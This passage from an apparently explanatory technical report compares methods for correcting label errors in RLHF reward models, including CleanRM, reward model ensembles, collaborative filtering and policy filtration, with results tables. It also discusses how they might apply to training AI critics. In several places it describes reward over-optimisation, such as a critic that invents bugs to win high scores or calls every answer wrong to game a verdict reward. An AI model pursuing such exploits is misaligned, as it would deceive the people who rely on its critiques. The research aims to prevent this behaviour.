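| Naive | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| FasTEN | 0.689 | 0.354 | 0.623 | 0.611 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| NDX | 0.705 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.635 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
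| TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

CleanRM raised the average safety score by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.16 for Llama. Five different corrections all helped both models, which is good evidence that label errors had harmed the policies. The methods ranked in the same order in every column. Unlike in the accuracy paradox, methods whose reward models were better at predicting clean test labels consistently produced better policies.

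The naive reward model explained 65 per cent of the variance in the clean PKU-SafeRLHF test labels. Using one error rate for the whole dataset raised this to 69 per cent, and the full method, which estimates a separate rate for each label, raised it to 80 per cent.

It is unclear whether the safety advantage would last in a longer run, because GRPO ran for only 20 steps, which Pan and colleagues chose partly to avoid over-optimisation. The judge counts refusals as safe, and the scores don't measure whether the policies still answered harmless requests. The comparison also lacks a policy trained with fully clean labels, which would show how much of the damage CleanRM repaired.

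### Combining several reward models

Without any clean labels, a developer can still train several reward models and average their scores. Suppose that each model's error is the sum of a shared part S and an independent part E. The average of k models then has an error variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E)}{k}$$

Suppose each reward model's error has a part shared by all the models and an independent part, each with a variance of 0.5. Averaging four models lowers the total variance from 1 to 0.625, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. If raters preferred long critiques full of invented bugs, every reward model trained on their choices would tend to overrate such critiques, and so would the average.

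Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging the reward models' scores with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, and the other lowers the average when the models disagree. They measured true quality with a gold reward model. With 25 per cent of the labels wrong, picking the best of many samples still led to over-optimisation under averaging, but not under the cautious rules. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty. Disagreement reveals errors only when the models make different mistakes, so these rules can't detect a shared error either.

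*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a single reward model with three output layers, which takes less compute to train than several large reward models. It reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models, and both avoided much of the decline seen with one ordinary reward model.

Removing bad labels may work better than averaging models trained on them. In Collaborative Reward Modeling, Zhang and colleagues train two reward models that choose data for each other. The researchers first sort the comparisons from easy to hard. In each batch, each model picks the comparisons it fits best, usually 80 per cent, and the other model trains on that selection. On the RewardBench test, one ordinary reward model scored 66.5 per cent, and averaging two models gave 68.8 per cent. The two models that had filtered each other's data scored 76.4 and 77.6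 per cent individually.

The filter also helped when the team flipped 40 per cent of the labels, raising the RewardBench score from 64.4 to 74.4 per cent. A single model that filtered its own data reached only 67.6 per cent, probably because it kept examples that matched its existing mistakes. The two-model filter could fail in the same way if most labels of a certain kind were wrong, since both models would easily fit the wrong labels.

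### Training on the highest and lowest scores

A developer can also keep the reward model unchanged and discard the outputs that it scores least reliably. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, grouped programs by their reward and compared each group's reward with how often its programs were correct. The relationship was less consistent for middling rewards than for high or low ones.

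The method samples several outputs for each prompt and ranks them by reward. It then trains with PPO on the best output and either the worst one or another chosen at random. The table shows the share of programming problems solved.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 74.2% | 70.8% | 15.2% |
| PPO, one output per prompt | 78.1% | 73.8% | 25.2% |
| PPO, several outputs, no filter | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
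| Best output only | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| Best and a random other | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| Best and worst | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

Compared with unfiltered PPO on several outputs, which is the fairest baseline, the better filter added 2.7 points on HumanEval and 3.2 on the LeetCode problems, or about five problems on each. The team also reported the best of five checkpoints for each method, so some of these differences may be luck. Training on the best output alone did badly, presumably because the model also needs poor outputs to learn what to avoid.

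Avoiding reward errors accounts for only part of the gains from filtering. Compared with PPO on one output per prompt, filtering raised accuracy on two sets of school mathematics problems by 2.1 and 2.8 points with a learned reward. It also added 1.7 and 0.4 points when the reward came from checking the final answer, a method that should produce far fewer errors. In a later experiment in the same paper, on a wider range of tasks, filtering improved logic and instruction following by about 2 points but made no difference to programming.

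This filter offers little protection against an exploit that gets very high scores. If a reward model scores invented bugs above good critiques, the filter will choose the invented bugs as the best output.

### Which corrections could help critics

Correcting for known error rates would probably add little to a verdict reward. If unsound critiques reach the right verdict half the time and sound ones always do, a is 0.5 and b is 0. The backward correction then gives 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO's normalisation makes these rewards equivalent to 1 and 0. The correction would also fail if a critic learned to call every answer wrong. Its unsound critiques of wrong answers would then always reach the right verdict, so a would be 1 on those answers and the reward could not distinguish unsound critiques from sound ones.

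Clean labels seem more useful for a critic trained on human preferences, since raters who share a misunderstanding can teach every reward model the same mistake. CleanRM works with yes-or-no labels for single outputs, so it can't use rankings of critiques directly. But critiques can be labelled that way, as CriticGPT's contractors did when they recorded whether each critique found the inserted bug and whether it invented a problem. A developer could have experts check 5 per cent of such labels, train one reward model with CleanRM's correction and one without, and train a critic from the same starting model against each.
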